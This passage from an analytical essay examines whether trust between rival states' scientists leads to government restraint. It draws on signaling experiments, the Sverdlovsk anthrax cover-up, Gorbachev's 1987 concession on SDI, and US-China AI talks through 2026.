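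Scientists trying to repeat the Kazakh project in AI would also need more help from their governments. NRDC could raise the money itself and needed little more from Washington than an export license for its seismometers. The most capable AI models belong to companies, and under the American restrictions in force in July 2026, Anthropic could not have shown Mythos 5 to Chinese testers without government approval, however much its researchers trusted them.

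## Whether words without cost change what a rival believes

Scientists can rarely open a test site or a data center on their own authority, so most of what they can offer a rival is words. In Fearon's game, words don't change a rival's beliefs if the speaker loses nothing by saying them. People who stress expert influence think a good argument can move a government anyway, while those who hold the third view put their hope in acts. The three positions lead to different predictions, and researchers have tested some of these on students, on the public and in government archives.

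### Costless threats in the laboratory

Tingley and Walter (2011), in *Can Cheap Talk Deter?*, had students play a game in which a defender faces eight challengers in turn. Each challenger chooses whether to challenge, and the defender, if challenged, fights or backs down. One defender in three was strong, meaning it earned more by fighting than by backing down. The rest were weak and earned 160 by backing down but only 70 by fighting. Weak defenders still had a reason to fight early on, because later challengers could see what they had done.

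The students first played the game five times without communicating. Then the defenders could tell each challenger, through the computer, whether they would fight. Nobody else saw the message, so a defender who broke their word lost nothing.

Only 38 percent of first challengers went ahead after receiving a threat, compared with 83 percent when there were no messages, even though in theory the messages should have made no difference. Weak defenders were also on average 16 percentage points more likely to fight the first challenger once they could threaten, although with only 16 defenders this result was on the edge of statistical significance. By the third challenger, threats had stopped deterring anyone. Challengers could by then see what the defender had done, and they relied on that.

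This result counts against the theory less than it seems to. The theory also predicts that the first challengers will stay out when nobody says anything, since even a weak defender gains by fighting early. The 83 percent is therefore the figure that departs from the theory, and the threats brought the students closer to perfectly rational play. Defenders sent a threat 91 percent of the time, so challengers could learn very little from one about who was strong. Tingley and Walter suggest that a threat showed the defender understood the game. They suspect that national leaders differ in skill about as much as students do. If so, words alone might matter most when two governments first deal with each other on a new subject.

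Their result is unusual for a game in which the players' interests conflict. Tingley and Walter review earlier experiments and find that costless messages helped players who already had a reason to cooperate but did little when their interests were opposed. In one bargaining experiment, players gained in the short term by lying, but others later punished them. *Only the illusion of possible collusion?* reports a similar split in a game based on the prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by betraying the other. Only players who thought they shared a goal with their competitor learned anything correct from its messages. Scientists who trust each other are likely to think they share a goal, but their governments may not.

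### Small costs often persuade no better than words

*Are Costly Signals More Credible?* (Quek 2016) tested in experiments whether threats work better when the sender pays to make them. Players with a strong reason to stand firm were more likely to pay for a threat, as the theory of costly signals predicts, but the players who received the threats were just as likely to give way whether or not the sender had paid. About half gave way to a threat that cost nothing, 51 percent in an internet sample and 56 percent in a laboratory at MIT.

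A later paper, Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020), suggests one reason. Quek asked 1,707 American adults to judge an imaginary country that threatens war over territory. Each person read about one kind of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 meant extremely costly, and then rated from 0 to 6 how likely the country was to carry out its threat.

| Kind of cost | Rating at cost 0 | Rating at cost 2 | Rating at cost 10 |
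|---|---|---|---|
| Paid already and lost whatever happens | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Paid only if the country backs down | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Paid in installments over time | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Paid already, but recovered if the country keeps its word | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

For three of the four kinds of cost, a small cost did no better than none. Quek's earlier experiments used a cost of 2, which may be why the receivers ignored it. Only the recoverable cost worked whether it was small or large, perhaps because people can easily see why a country would want its money back.

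All four ratings in the cost 0 column are for a threat that costs nothing, yet they run from 3.11 to 4.45. Each person was randomly assigned a version to read, so the description alone moved the rating, and by more than a high cost did in three of the four rows. How people hear about a signal seems to matter about as much as its cost to the sender.

### Why a promise of restraint is harder to believe

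These experiments all tested threats, whereas scientists usually bring home reassurances. A threat can depend on a reassurance, since "stop or I'll shoot" works only if the other person believes that stopping will save him. But someone making a threat wants to seem more hostile than he may be, while someone offering reassurance wants to seem less hostile. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, argues that this difference makes reassurance harder for several reasons.

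A rising state has good reason to behave well while it is weak, whatever it plans to do later. Yoder thinks this is why Americans found China's intentions so hard to judge in the early 2000s. Beijing was mostly cooperating with the existing order then, but a China that meant to overturn it later would have cooperated too.

Honest states also have to give up more to reassure a rival than to threaten one. A leader who will fight loses nothing by publicly promising to, because he will never face voters angry that he backed down. To reassure a rival, a leader who really will hold back usually has to give up weapons or influence that might be useful against someone else. Voters are also a weaker guarantee of assurances than of threats. In the experiments Yoder cites, the public punished leaders less for breaking an assurance than for backing down from a threat, or did not punish them at all.

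A third difficulty is working out which of a rival's intentions a friendly act reveals. If China shared its methods for stopping AI models from helping terrorists, Americans would learn something about its attitude to terrorism but perhaps nothing about its intentions toward Taiwan.

*Quick on the Draw* found the same imbalance in a survey experiment on a representative sample of Americans. Respondents took it as real evidence of hostility when a foreign country mobilized a small part of its army, but doubted that the gesture was sincere even when the country withdrew a large part.

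Yoder and Haynes tested reassurance directly by paying 321 people, nearly all of them students at Purdue University, to play Kydd's two-round game. The players could not talk, only cooperate or defect. Cooperation was better evidence that a player was benign when the opening round was worth more. Benign players made just under 60 percent of the cooperative moves when that round was worth a fifth of the main one, and nearly 85 percent when it was worth twice as much. The other players noticed the difference and raised their trust accordingly.

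But they did not raise it enough. Under the best conditions in the experiment, with a two-in-three chance that the other player was benign, pairs of benign players cooperated only 54 percent of the time, while Kydd's model predicts 100 percent. When the chance was one in three, benign pairs cooperated only 20 to 40 percent of the time, even at middling stakes.

Much of the failure came from players who were more pessimistic than the evidence justified. Among benign players who would have earned more by cooperating at the start, those who defected guessed the other player's type correctly 65 percent of the time, compared with 79 percent for those who cooperated.

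Starting trust therefore mattered a good deal, so scientists may have a role even if their word proves nothing by itself. If contact between scientists made officials a little less suspicious to begin with, a costly gesture from the rival would be more likely to succeed. The experiment doesn't show that scientists can reduce suspicion in this way, because the experimenters told the players the odds, and nobody can tell a president the true odds that Beijing is benign.

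### Who hears the message

People also respond differently to the same reassurance. Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2020), in *The Price of Peace*, ran two survey experiments with members of the American public on the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. After a costly signal, the people who had needed the least reassurance changed their minds most. Suspicious people mostly stayed suspicious, so the signal left the public more divided. A scientist who returns from Beijing with good news may likewise persuade only the colleagues who already agreed.

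These results come from students, so they may not apply to governments. An earlier study, which Yoder and Haynes cite, found that military officers and students given the same foreign policy problem made different choices and sought different amounts of information. Yoder and Haynes argue that if officials reason better than students, a pattern that appears even among students probably holds for officials too. By the same logic, officials might cooperate more often than the students did, so the 54 percent is a poor guide to how often real states would succeed.

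Direct evidence on politicians is scarce. In a 2018 study, Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon ran a signaling experiment on current and former members of Israel's parliament. The politicians responded to costly signals much as the public did, and their responses also varied with their general outlook on foreign policy.

Even an experiment with a perfect sample of ministers would miss part of how a government judges a message. In an experiment, one person reads one message and answers within minutes. A government receives the message among hundreds of others and has intelligence services, rival departments and months to look for contrary evidence. Studying that process requires archival records.

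### What moved officials in the Cold War

In *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals*, Katagiri and Min (2018) applied machine learning to more than 18,000 American documents from the Berlin crisis of 1958 to 1963, when the Soviet Union tried to force Western troops out of the city. For each week, they measured Soviet and East German officials' public statements, private statements and actions, and how determined the White House thought Moscow was.

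Actions influenced the White House most, followed by private statements and then public ones. This contradicts the usual theory that public statements count for more because they make it harder for a leader to back down.

Katagiri and Min attribute the result to noise in public statements. An American monitoring service recorded over 10,700 Soviet public items on Berlin in those years, more than 30 a week, and many were aimed at Soviet citizens or allies, while a private message had one reader. When Khrushchev began writing privately to Kennedy in 1961, Kennedy welcomed letters free of Cold War polemics, in which neither man had to address a wider audience.

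They also describe a costly public signal that went wrong. In October 1973, during the Arab-Israeli war, the Nixon administration put American forces on worldwide alert to warn Moscow against intervening. Soviet leaders were baffled, and many decided that Nixon was trying to distract Americans from the Watergate scandal.

This is encouraging for quiet channels, but less so for those between scientists. The private messages in the study came from people who spoke for their governments, and most were about how hard Moscow would push, whereas scientists want to convey how far it would hold back. Both private and public statements also had a small effect compared with actions.

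In *Knowing the Adversary* (2014), the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo used tens of thousands of archival documents to study how governments judge a rival's long-term intentions. She compared British views of Nazi Germany in the 1930s with the Carter and Reagan administrations' views of the Soviet Union. Leaders relied heavily on vivid impressions, especially from meeting the other leader in person, and on information that fitted their existing beliefs. Intelligence services mostly counted weapons, because that was what they knew how to do. Neither group looked, as signaling theorists advise, for acts that a hostile state would have too much to lose by copying.

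Reagan's meetings with Gorbachev helped convince him, correctly, that Gorbachev was a new kind of Soviet leader, while much of US intelligence, which was watching the Soviet arsenal, saw little change. Chamberlain came away from his first meeting with Hitler in 1938 wrongly believing that Hitler would keep his word. Personal impressions influence leaders, but these two cases give no reason to think that they make leaders' judgments more accurate.

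### The anthrax deaths in Sverdlovsk

Scientists form impressions of each other in the same way, and they can be wrong for years. The worst case is the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons program, which breached the 1972 treaty. Much of the work went on inside Biopreparat, which presented itself as a civilian maker of medicines and vaccines.

In April and May 1979, at least 66 people died of anthrax in Sverdlovsk, a closed industrial city in the Urals now called Yekaterinburg. Anthrax is a bacterial disease of livestock that people can catch from infected meat or, much more rarely, by breathing in spores. When the US government asked about the deaths in 1980, the Soviet government replied that people had eaten meat from sick animals. American intelligence agencies believed that spores had escaped from a military biology laboratory in the city.

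Matthew Meselson, a Harvard molecular biologist, found the Soviet explanation plausible. He had helped persuade the Nixon administration to give up American biological weapons in 1969, and the CIA had asked for his advice on the Sverdlovsk reports. His reasons were that anthrax was common among animals in the region and that the deaths were spread over about six weeks. Most experts then thought that people who inhaled spores from a single cloud would fall ill within days.

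Meselson also had reason to doubt his own government. In 1981 it accused the Soviet Union of supplying a poison called "yellow rain" for use in Southeast Asia, but he and other scientists found that samples of the supposed poison were mostly bee droppings.

In 1986 Meselson went to Moscow and questioned health officials about the outbreak. Two years later several of them came to the United States and presented their case to American scientists, with photographs from autopsies. One of them, Pyotr Burgasov, had gone to Sverdlovsk during the outbreak, when he was a deputy health minister. Many in the audience found the meat story plausible, as did Meselson. Meanwhile the two countries' academies of science met regularly to discuss arms control, eventually including biological weapons, and the secret Soviet program continued throughout.

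Evidence from inside the country discredited the story. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain and described the program. Russian and American journalists found witnesses in Sverdlovsk who contradicted the official account. In May 1992 President Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief there in 1979, said that the military had caused the outbreak.

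A month later Meselson took a team to the city. The KGB had removed the hospital records, but two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, had hidden tissue samples and notes from 42 autopsies. The damage was mostly in the chest, as it would be in people who had inhaled the spores. Meselson's wife, the sociologist Jeanne Guillemin, interviewed the victims' families to find out where each person had been in early April.

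When the team mapped those places, most of them fell in a narrow strip running south from the military laboratory. Beyond the city, animals had died in villages along the same line, as far as 50 kilometers away. Weather records showed that the wind had blown in that direction on Monday, April 2, and cases caused by bad meat would not have lined up with the wind. Meselson and his colleagues, two of them Russian, published the result in *Science* in 1994. They also concluded that inhaled spores could take weeks to cause illness, which removed the best scientific argument for the meat story.

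### Those who lied and those who did not know

The Soviet scientists whom Westerners met in those years were in very different positions. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a respected biochemist and a vice president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, knew about the program because he had helped create it. In the early 1970s he urged the leadership to use new genetic methods to develop weapons. He promoted this work, which his country had just promised not to do, through the same kind of access that Artsimovich and Velikhov used to support arms control.

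Most Soviet biologists had no such knowledge. Biopreparat gave even its own staff cover stories, and some doctors in Sverdlovsk believed the meat story because their superiors had told it to them.

To an American trying to judge the Soviet government, a lying colleague and an honest but uninformed one sounded alike. Close questioning and long acquaintance may expose the liar, but they will make the uninformed colleague more convincing, because she has nothing to hide. It helps more to ask her what she has seen herself and who decides what she is allowed to see.

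Soviet physicists had been able to check the American claim about missile decoys themselves, but nobody in Boston could check a claim about deaths in a closed city. The Soviet side had chosen the photographs that the visitors brought in 1988. The Americans treated a question about hidden facts as though it were a question about medicine, on which they and their guests were equals.

Defenders of scientific contact can reply that it also helped uncover the truth. Meselson had spent years asking to visit Sverdlovsk and knew whom to approach when a visit became possible. His team worked with Russian doctors, and their jointly published finding was harder for Russian nationalists to dismiss than a CIA accusation. He was also a very credible witness against the Soviet account because he had defended it before.

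This reply is true, but the visit came 13 years after the deaths, when the Soviet Union no longer existed. The defector, the journalists and the pathologists who hid the evidence did not depend on exchanges between academies. Contact between scientists helped to establish the facts once a government was willing to release them. During the 1980s, when the information could have affected arms control, such contact mainly led people to take a false story more seriously.

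Inspection was more effective. In January 1991 British and American specialists visited four Biopreparat sites under an arrangement between the governments. Although their hosts lied about the work, the visitors saw equipment and buildings that made little sense for vaccines, and went home convinced that the program was for weapons.

### How far each position survives

The strict claim that words without cost change nothing is wrong as a description of how people behave. Students backed down from empty threats, Kennedy's officials paid attention to private messages, and Reagan trusted his own impression of Gorbachev. The realists' warning that such words can deceive has more support, and the danger exists partly because people do respond to them. In the Sverdlovsk case, for about a decade, intelligent people who knew their counterparts believed a costless story more than they should have.

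The case for expert influence depends on whether the listener can test what the expert says. If a Chinese researcher reports that a certain trick gets past the safeguards of a publicly available AI model, her claim can be tested, like the physicists' claims about decoys, because an American lab can try the trick the same afternoon. If she reports that Beijing has shelved a dangerous model, her American friends are in the same position as Meselson in 1988. They can judge her character and reasoning, but they can't check whether the model has been shelved.

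The third view holds up best. Actions counted for more than words in the Berlin archive, and costlier gestures earned more trust in Kydd's game. But three of the four kinds of small cost failed to impress people in Quek's surveys, Americans doubted even large withdrawals, and the Soviet leadership misread a nuclear alert. Supporters of the third view tend to overlook that an act that would convince a perfectly rational observer can fail with real officials who expect the worst or don't understand what it cost. Someone has to explain to those officials why a government that meant to cheat would not have done it. Scientists who know the rival's laboratories may be well placed to do that, and officials who doubt the explanation can examine the act for themselves.

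## Whether scientists caused the restraint that followed

A government that shows restraint after scientists urge it to may have other reasons for doing so. Gorbachev listened to physicists while the Soviet economy was failing. The United States and China agreed to talk about AI after two years of appeals from experts, but the agreement also came five weeks after an American company announced a model that alarmed both governments.

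### How to test the claim

A claim that scientists caused a decision should pass three tests:

1. The idea reached the person who decided before the decision.
2. That person's reasons reflect the idea, preferably in records that were private at the time.
3. The rival explanations predict something different from what happened.

Whether experts proposed a measure before governments agreed to it is the easiest test of influence to pass and the weakest evidence, because experts propose so many things. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agreement would match some earlier expert proposal 95 percent of the time if experts had influence and 80 percent of the time if officials never read their work. Someone who initially thought influence was 50 percent likely should raise that estimate to only 54 percent after seeing a match.

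An unusual detail shared by both texts is much better evidence. If such a detail would appear in 30 percent of agreements that experts influenced and 5 percent of agreements they did not, finding one should raise the estimate to 86 percent. The American wording in the 1983 Soviet draft treaty on anti-satellite weapons is evidence of this kind.

A leader's stated reasons for restraint may also differ from his real ones. In public he gives the reasons that suit him, and even in a closed meeting he may choose the argument most likely to persuade his colleagues.

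### Gorbachev's change of position in February 1987

At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, Gorbachev offered deep cuts in nuclear missiles on condition that the United States accept limits on SDI, Reagan's missile defense program. Reagan refused, and the summit ended without an agreement. Four months later, Gorbachev dropped the condition for medium-range missiles. In December 1987 he and Reagan signed a treaty that eliminated more than 2,600 land-based missiles. It was a clear case of restraint, and the Soviet Union gave up more than twice as many missiles as the United States did.

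The usual argument that scientists influenced Gorbachev begins with his advisers telling him that cheap countermeasures could defeat SDI. Von Hippel adds two events just before the decision. Sakharov, whom Gorbachev had allowed home from exile in December 1986, argued publicly that SDI would collapse under its own weight and that Gorbachev should not miss the chance to negotiate deep cuts. In February 1987, Yakovlev wrote Gorbachev a memo urging him to separate disarmament from SDI, and by von Hippel's account, Gorbachev quickly agreed.

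This passes the timing test, but the idea was not new. Gorbachev had called missile defense a fantasy in September 1985 and publicly suggested a separate agreement on medium-range missiles the next month. He still tied those missiles to SDI at Reykjavik a year later. He had heard the advice for more than a year without following it, so the advice alone cannot explain why he followed it in February 1987.

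Other things had also changed that winter. The Democrats had won control of the Senate, and the Iran-Contra scandal, over secret American arms sales to Iran, had weakened Reagan. World oil prices had collapsed during 1986, cutting Soviet export earnings. Von Hippel himself stresses that SDI began to look less threatening to Moscow as Congress restricted it and rejected the administration's attempt to reinterpret the ABM Treaty.

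Garwin and other American critics of SDI also deserve some credit for that. But they were persuading Congress, whose members didn't have to trust a Soviet physicist. Sakharov's role is also weak evidence for trust across borders. He had spent almost seven years in Gorky, a city closed to foreigners, and could judge SDI without American help.

### Economic decline as the rival explanation

Evangelista and von Hippel both give foreign contacts a real part in Soviet arms control. But the political scientists Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth argued in *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War* (2000/01) that the Soviet Union retreated mainly because it could no longer afford to compete. Its growth had fallen behind its rivals', its army and allies were expensive, and it had no share in the new system in which Western companies spread production and research across many countries.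 They saw the new ideas as largely a response to these pressures. They pointed out that many officials who disliked Gorbachev's thinking, some of them in the military, also accepted that the country had to cut back.

Robert English, a historian of Soviet reformers, replied in *Power, Ideas, and New Evidence on the Cold War's End* (2002). He agreed that decline mattered but denied that it determined how Soviet leaders responded. The reformers' ideas had developed among Soviet intellectuals well before the crisis of the 1980s, so the crisis could not have produced them. English also thought that Brooks and Wohlforth relied too much on what conservative officials said years later. For example, a general who opposed a concession in 1987 might well recall in 1995 that he had seen the need for it.

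Each side can cite documents from the time. The best one for Brooks and Wohlforth is a set of notes by Gorbachev's aide Anatoly Chernyaev from October 1986. They record Gorbachev privately telling colleagues, as he prepared for Reykjavik, that the country was at the limit of its capabilities and would lose another round of the arms race. His concern in that remark was money and industry. Gorbachev also wrote in his memoirs that military spending took 40 percent of the state budget, not the 16 percent officials had told him. The memoirs are weaker evidence, for the same reason the conservatives' recollections are.

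On the other side, Yakovlev's memo, the 1984 report that recommended cheap countermeasures, and Sakharov's public statements show that people were making the argument to Gorbachev or within his hearing, but not that it influenced him. Yakovlev wrote his memo in the same week the leadership made its decision, which is late for the memo to have been the origin of the policy. He may have been supplying arguments for a step that Gorbachev had almost decided to take.

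The October remark also fits the scientists' case better than it first seems to. A country that cannot afford another arms race has a strong reason to want a treaty. But if it believes that SDI might work, it has an equally strong reason to make limits on SDI a condition of the treaty, because it could not afford to build its own. Gorbachev insisted on this condition a week after making the remark. The same economic pressure could therefore support either keeping the condition or dropping it, depending on how dangerous SDI was, which was a question for physicists.

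Events before 1985 help separate the explanations. The Soviet economy was already in trouble in November 1983, when Yuri Andropov's government walked out of the talks on medium-range missiles. Economic pressure without a receptive leader did not produce a concession then. Brooks and Wohlforth could answer that the pressure was still growing and that old leaders respond slowly to bad news. That may be true, but an explanation that allows a delay of any length is difficult to test.

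Other facts weaken the case that scientists caused the restraint. Gorbachev kept the link between SDI and long-range missiles until 1989, which he would have had no reason to do if scientists had fully convinced him that SDI was harmless. The INF Treaty also removed American Pershing II missiles from West Germany, from where they could reach Soviet territory in minutes, so a Soviet leader might have wanted the treaty even without scientists' advice.

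Economic decline and the scientists' advice were probably both necessary. Suppose the decision had a 10 percent chance of being made with either one alone and a 60 percent chance with both. Removing either one would then lower the chance by 50 points. In that case, Evangelista could be right that the advice made most of the difference, Brooks and Wohlforth could be right that the decline did, and it would make no sense to ask what share of the credit each cause deserves.

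If this is correct, scientists will probably influence a rival government's decisions mostly when it already has a reason to seek restraint. They cannot create a fiscal crisis, but they can work out in advance which concessions would be safe.

### Geneva and the nuclear statement, 2024

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The American team, led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, was mostly technical, while the Chinese team, led by Yang Tao, who ran the foreign ministry's department for North America, was mostly political.

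Accounts differ on what the meeting was about. MacCarthy and Schonander describe a discussion of military uses of AI, while Singer writes that the Americans came to talk in detail about the most extreme risks. Singer adds that the Chinese wanted Washington to lift its export controls. Some people proposed "chips for safety," in which Washington would sell more advanced chips in return for Chinese safety commitments, but the Americans rejected it. Neither government agreed to any limits.

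The statement on human control of nuclear weapons followed that November, when President Joe Biden and Xi met in Lima. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, an article in a newsletter on Chinese AI safety, presents the statement as a result of the Geneva talks, but Singer judges that the talks failed to make meaningful progress.

The timing fits the newsletter's account, but the United States had already committed itself to human control before the talks, in its 2022 nuclear policy review. Less than two weeks before the Geneva meeting, an American official publicly urged China and Russia to make the same commitment. The meeting may have helped Beijing to agree, but it did not produce the American position.

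The statement was formally an act of restraint, but it probably stopped nothing, since neither government is known to have wanted to let a machine launch nuclear weapons. It also left a large area unrestricted, including AI systems that warn of incoming missiles. A president might have ten minutes to decide whether to believe such a warning. Sun Chenghao, a Tsinghua researcher whose proposals the newsletter summarizes, considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic and wants the two governments to agree on more detailed red lines instead.

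The statement may still have had some value as a precaution. After Lima, a future Chinese or American leader who gave a machine more authority over nuclear weapons would be breaking a joint promise, although the other side would have trouble finding out.

### Three summits in 2026

The governments held no formal talks on AI for the next year and a half. Unofficial dialogues continued, and Kimmel cites a count of about a dozen. At Davos in January 2026, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for a return to official talks. At the Munich Security Conference in February, the former Chinese vice foreign minister Fu Ying urged cooperation on catastrophic risks.

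On April 7, Anthropic announced what its Mythos model could do. Trump visited Beijing from May 13 to 15, and afterwards China's foreign ministry announced that the two presidents had agreed to set up an official AI dialogue. The American government had not yet issued a similar statement when the Washington think tank CSIS published *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. But Bessent described planned "AI protocols" as one of the trip's three most important achievements. He said they would help keep powerful models away from non-state groups, and that talks could begin in four to eight weeks.

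The talks began after about eighteen weeks. Just before the September summit, Stan (2026) noted in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that the governments had signed nothing on AI guardrails since May. They held their first discussion that weekend, as part of the eighth round of their economic and trade consultations, according to China's commerce ministry, quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The same round covered tariff cuts and plans for trade and investment councils. Bessent, who led the American side, is a former hedge fund manager. In July, there had been rumors that China might send Cai Qi, one of its most senior party leaders, and MacCarthy and Schonander had urged Washington to match senior officials with real technical experts.

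Xi then spent three days in the United States. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, and a channel for the two governments to contact each other about AI incidents. China's State Council announced both too, but called the subject AI instead of super intelligence. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. The Americans promised the next meeting "by November" and the Chinese promised it "in November."

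Neither text limits what a government may build or use. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what the governments would have to tell each other. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. In the Carnegie Endowment essay *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety*, Prescott (2026) accused both governments and the AI industry of choosing ceremony over action.

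The third meeting was in Shenzhen on November 19, during a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders. On November 10, Bessent had said the meeting would advance the new dialogue. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a news report on his speech, quotes him as expecting the two sides to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release. On November 16, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies can rent in foreign data centers.

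At the meeting, Trump warned that regulation could hold back innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026). The next day, Bessent announced an understanding about military AI. Its wording matters, but Bessent gave more than one version in a single television interview, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He first said that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions, and later that no major operation should be launched without human involvement.

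The first version would be a severe limit. If a person had to take part in every decision, both armed forces would have to give up capabilities they want. Defenses against incoming missiles sometimes have to fire within seconds, and both countries are developing drones that can operate when an enemy jams their radio links. Under the last version, they would give up almost nothing, because no general staff plans to let software start a war. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reported that, by late November, neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

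It is also unclear whether the dialogue held a separate session in November. 凤凰网's *美财长：中美将在深圳继续讨论AI问题* (2026), a report by the Hong Kong broadcaster Phoenix, says Bessent stated in September that senior officials would meet again in Shenzhen in about two months to discuss AI risks and the incident channel. AsiaOne's account of his remarks after the trip covers chips, trade and military AI, but mentions no separate session and names no participants. Officials may have met without publicity, or the governments may have counted the presidents' conversation as the promised session. The difference matters because a meeting between presidents leaves little room for experts who test models.

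| Meeting | Main participants | Outcome on AI | Did it stop something a government wanted to do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | American technical experts, Chinese foreign policy officials | None | No |
| Lima, November 2024 | Biden and Xi | Statement on human control of nuclear use | Probably not |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Trump and Xi | Plan for a dialogue | No |
| Washington, September 2026 | Trade negotiators, then Trump and Xi | Dialogue and incident channel | No |
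| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Trump and Xi | Understanding on humans in military decisions | Only on the broadest reading |

### Experts, alarm or summit politics

None of these outcomes clearly restrained a government, so there is little restraint to attribute to anyone. But the return to official talks is a change in behavior, and the same tests apply to it.

Summit politics explains the dates of the agreements very well, because every one in the record came out of a meeting between presidents, who like to have something to announce. It also explains why the texts are vague and why the promised talks started so late. Yet Trump and Xi set up no AI dialogue when they met in South Korea in October 2025, although the unofficial dialogues were already running. In that case, a summit and existing talks among experts were not enough to produce one.

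Mythos is the most obvious change between that meeting and the one in Beijing. MacCarthy and Schonander call its announcement the turning point for restarting talks, and the reasons officials gave fit this account. Bessent had warned that AI could be used to attack American banks on a large scale, and he described the talks as a way to keep non-state groups from getting powerful models, the danger that Mythos had made vivid. In China, a leading foreign policy institute cited the model in an essay that same week as an example of how quickly the risks were growing.

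This comparison rests on two summits, and other things had changed between them. Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese state media and commentators instead said Washington wanted talks because it feared it was losing the AI race. They pointed to the AI partnerships China had signed with 28 countries in July. Those partnerships came too late to explain an agreement made in May, though a more general American worry about Chinese models might explain it.

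Experts have the best claim to have influenced the incident channel. Ruhl (2024) proposed such a channel in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, weeks after the Geneva meeting and more than two years before the governments agreed to it. In the days around the Beijing summit, Xiao and another Chinese scholar, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, called for ways to communicate about incidents. Singer, who organizes unofficial dialogues, argued that same week for talks on how to test models, and Bessent promised an exchange on testing in November.

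All of this passes the timing test. But a hotline is a fairly obvious idea for two nuclear powers that already have one, and experts had proposed most of the other things the governments might have agreed on. Matching details would be stronger evidence of influence. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a set of expert recommendations, argues that existing hotlines fall short in speed, expertise, protocols and resilience, and that American officials need to be able to reach Chinese counterparts who understand the technology. The September announcements address none of these points. If experts influenced the decision, the details they cared about most were not yet in the published text.

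Trust among scientists may lead to restraint later. Officials often announce an agreement first and work out the details afterwards. The American scientists who argued for limits on missile defense in 1964 waited eight years for a treaty, and someone judging their efforts after two years would have concluded that they had failed.

The alarm also came from scientists' work. Anthropic's researchers discovered what Mythos could do, and the company made it public. The Chinese essay that mentioned the model also drew on the International AI Safety Report, which scientists from many countries write. Without people able to recognize and explain the danger, the capability might have gone unnoticed until someone used it. As in 1987, the effects of pressure and expertise are hard to separate.

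The record gives much less support to the idea that trust between American and Chinese scientists caused the restraint. Officials in Beijing did not have to take an American scientist's word that Mythos was dangerous, since the software flaws were real and companies were rushing to fix them. Chinese scientists did not get to test the model, and both governments entered the talks with their own reasons to worry about hackers. The events of 2026 would probably have been much the same if the scientists had never met, although their earlier meetings may have given officials a ready list of topics to discuss.

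The chip controls of November 16 suggest that the dialogue had not changed how Washington judged Beijing by then. If the talks had made the administration more confident about Beijing's intentions, it could easily have postponed the announcement until after the summit, which was three days away. Bessent said that the understanding on military AI had nothing to do with competition, and that American labs had to keep their lead as the best defense against dangerous Chinese models. Supporters of the dialogue also want it kept apart from export controls, so the timing does not show that the dialogue is a sham.

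The reasons test cannot yet be applied properly. Historians can compare what Gorbachev said in public with what he told his colleagues a week before Reykjavik. For 2026 they have fact sheets, press briefings and television interviews, all of which the two governments wrote or gave with an audience in mind. If a memo from a scientist changed anyone's mind in Washington or Beijing that spring, it is probably still secret.

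## Whose word about a rival a government believes

A scientist's memo can change a minister's mind only if the minister believes it. A minister who reads that Beijing will keep a promise will want to know how the scientist found out, who employs her and what she hoped to find. Whether company researchers, government experts or independent academics make the best messengers depends on how much each of these things matters. In political scientists' models of the problem, a biased adviser can be more useful than a neutral one, and people who want peace above everything else may be badly placed to bring it about.

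### Good news from a hawk

The political scientist Randall Calvert explained why a biased adviser can be useful in *The Value of Biased Information* (1985). All advice is imperfect, so a leader has to judge how much weight to give each recommendation. Advice to trust a rival is far more informative from someone who almost never gives it than from someone who nearly always does.

In the earlier example, Washington put the chance that Beijing was trustworthy at 40 percent and would hold back only if that chance rose above 60 percent. Suppose it can now ask either a hawk, who leans toward confrontation, or a dove, who leans toward cooperation. The two are equally good judges but err in opposite directions. If Beijing is trustworthy, the hawk recognizes this 40 percent of the time and the dove 95 percent. If Beijing is not trustworthy, the hawk wrongly vouches for it 5 percent of the time and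 the dove 60 percent.

| Report | Belief in Beijing, starting from 0.40 | Belief in Beijing, starting from 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| The hawk vouches for Beijing | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| The hawk warns against it | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| The dove vouches for Beijing | 0.51 | 0.83 |
| The dove warns against it | 0.08 | 0.27 |

If Washington starts out suspicious, only good news from the hawk can make it hold back. It would race even after good news from the dove, so it gains nothing by asking him. If it starts out trusting, at 0.75, it should ask the dove, because only his warning would change its decision. Calvert concluded that a rational leader may do well to listen to people who share her leanings, which otherwise looks closed-minded. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applied the argument to foreign policy and thought it mattered most to leaders who have to answer for their mistakes.

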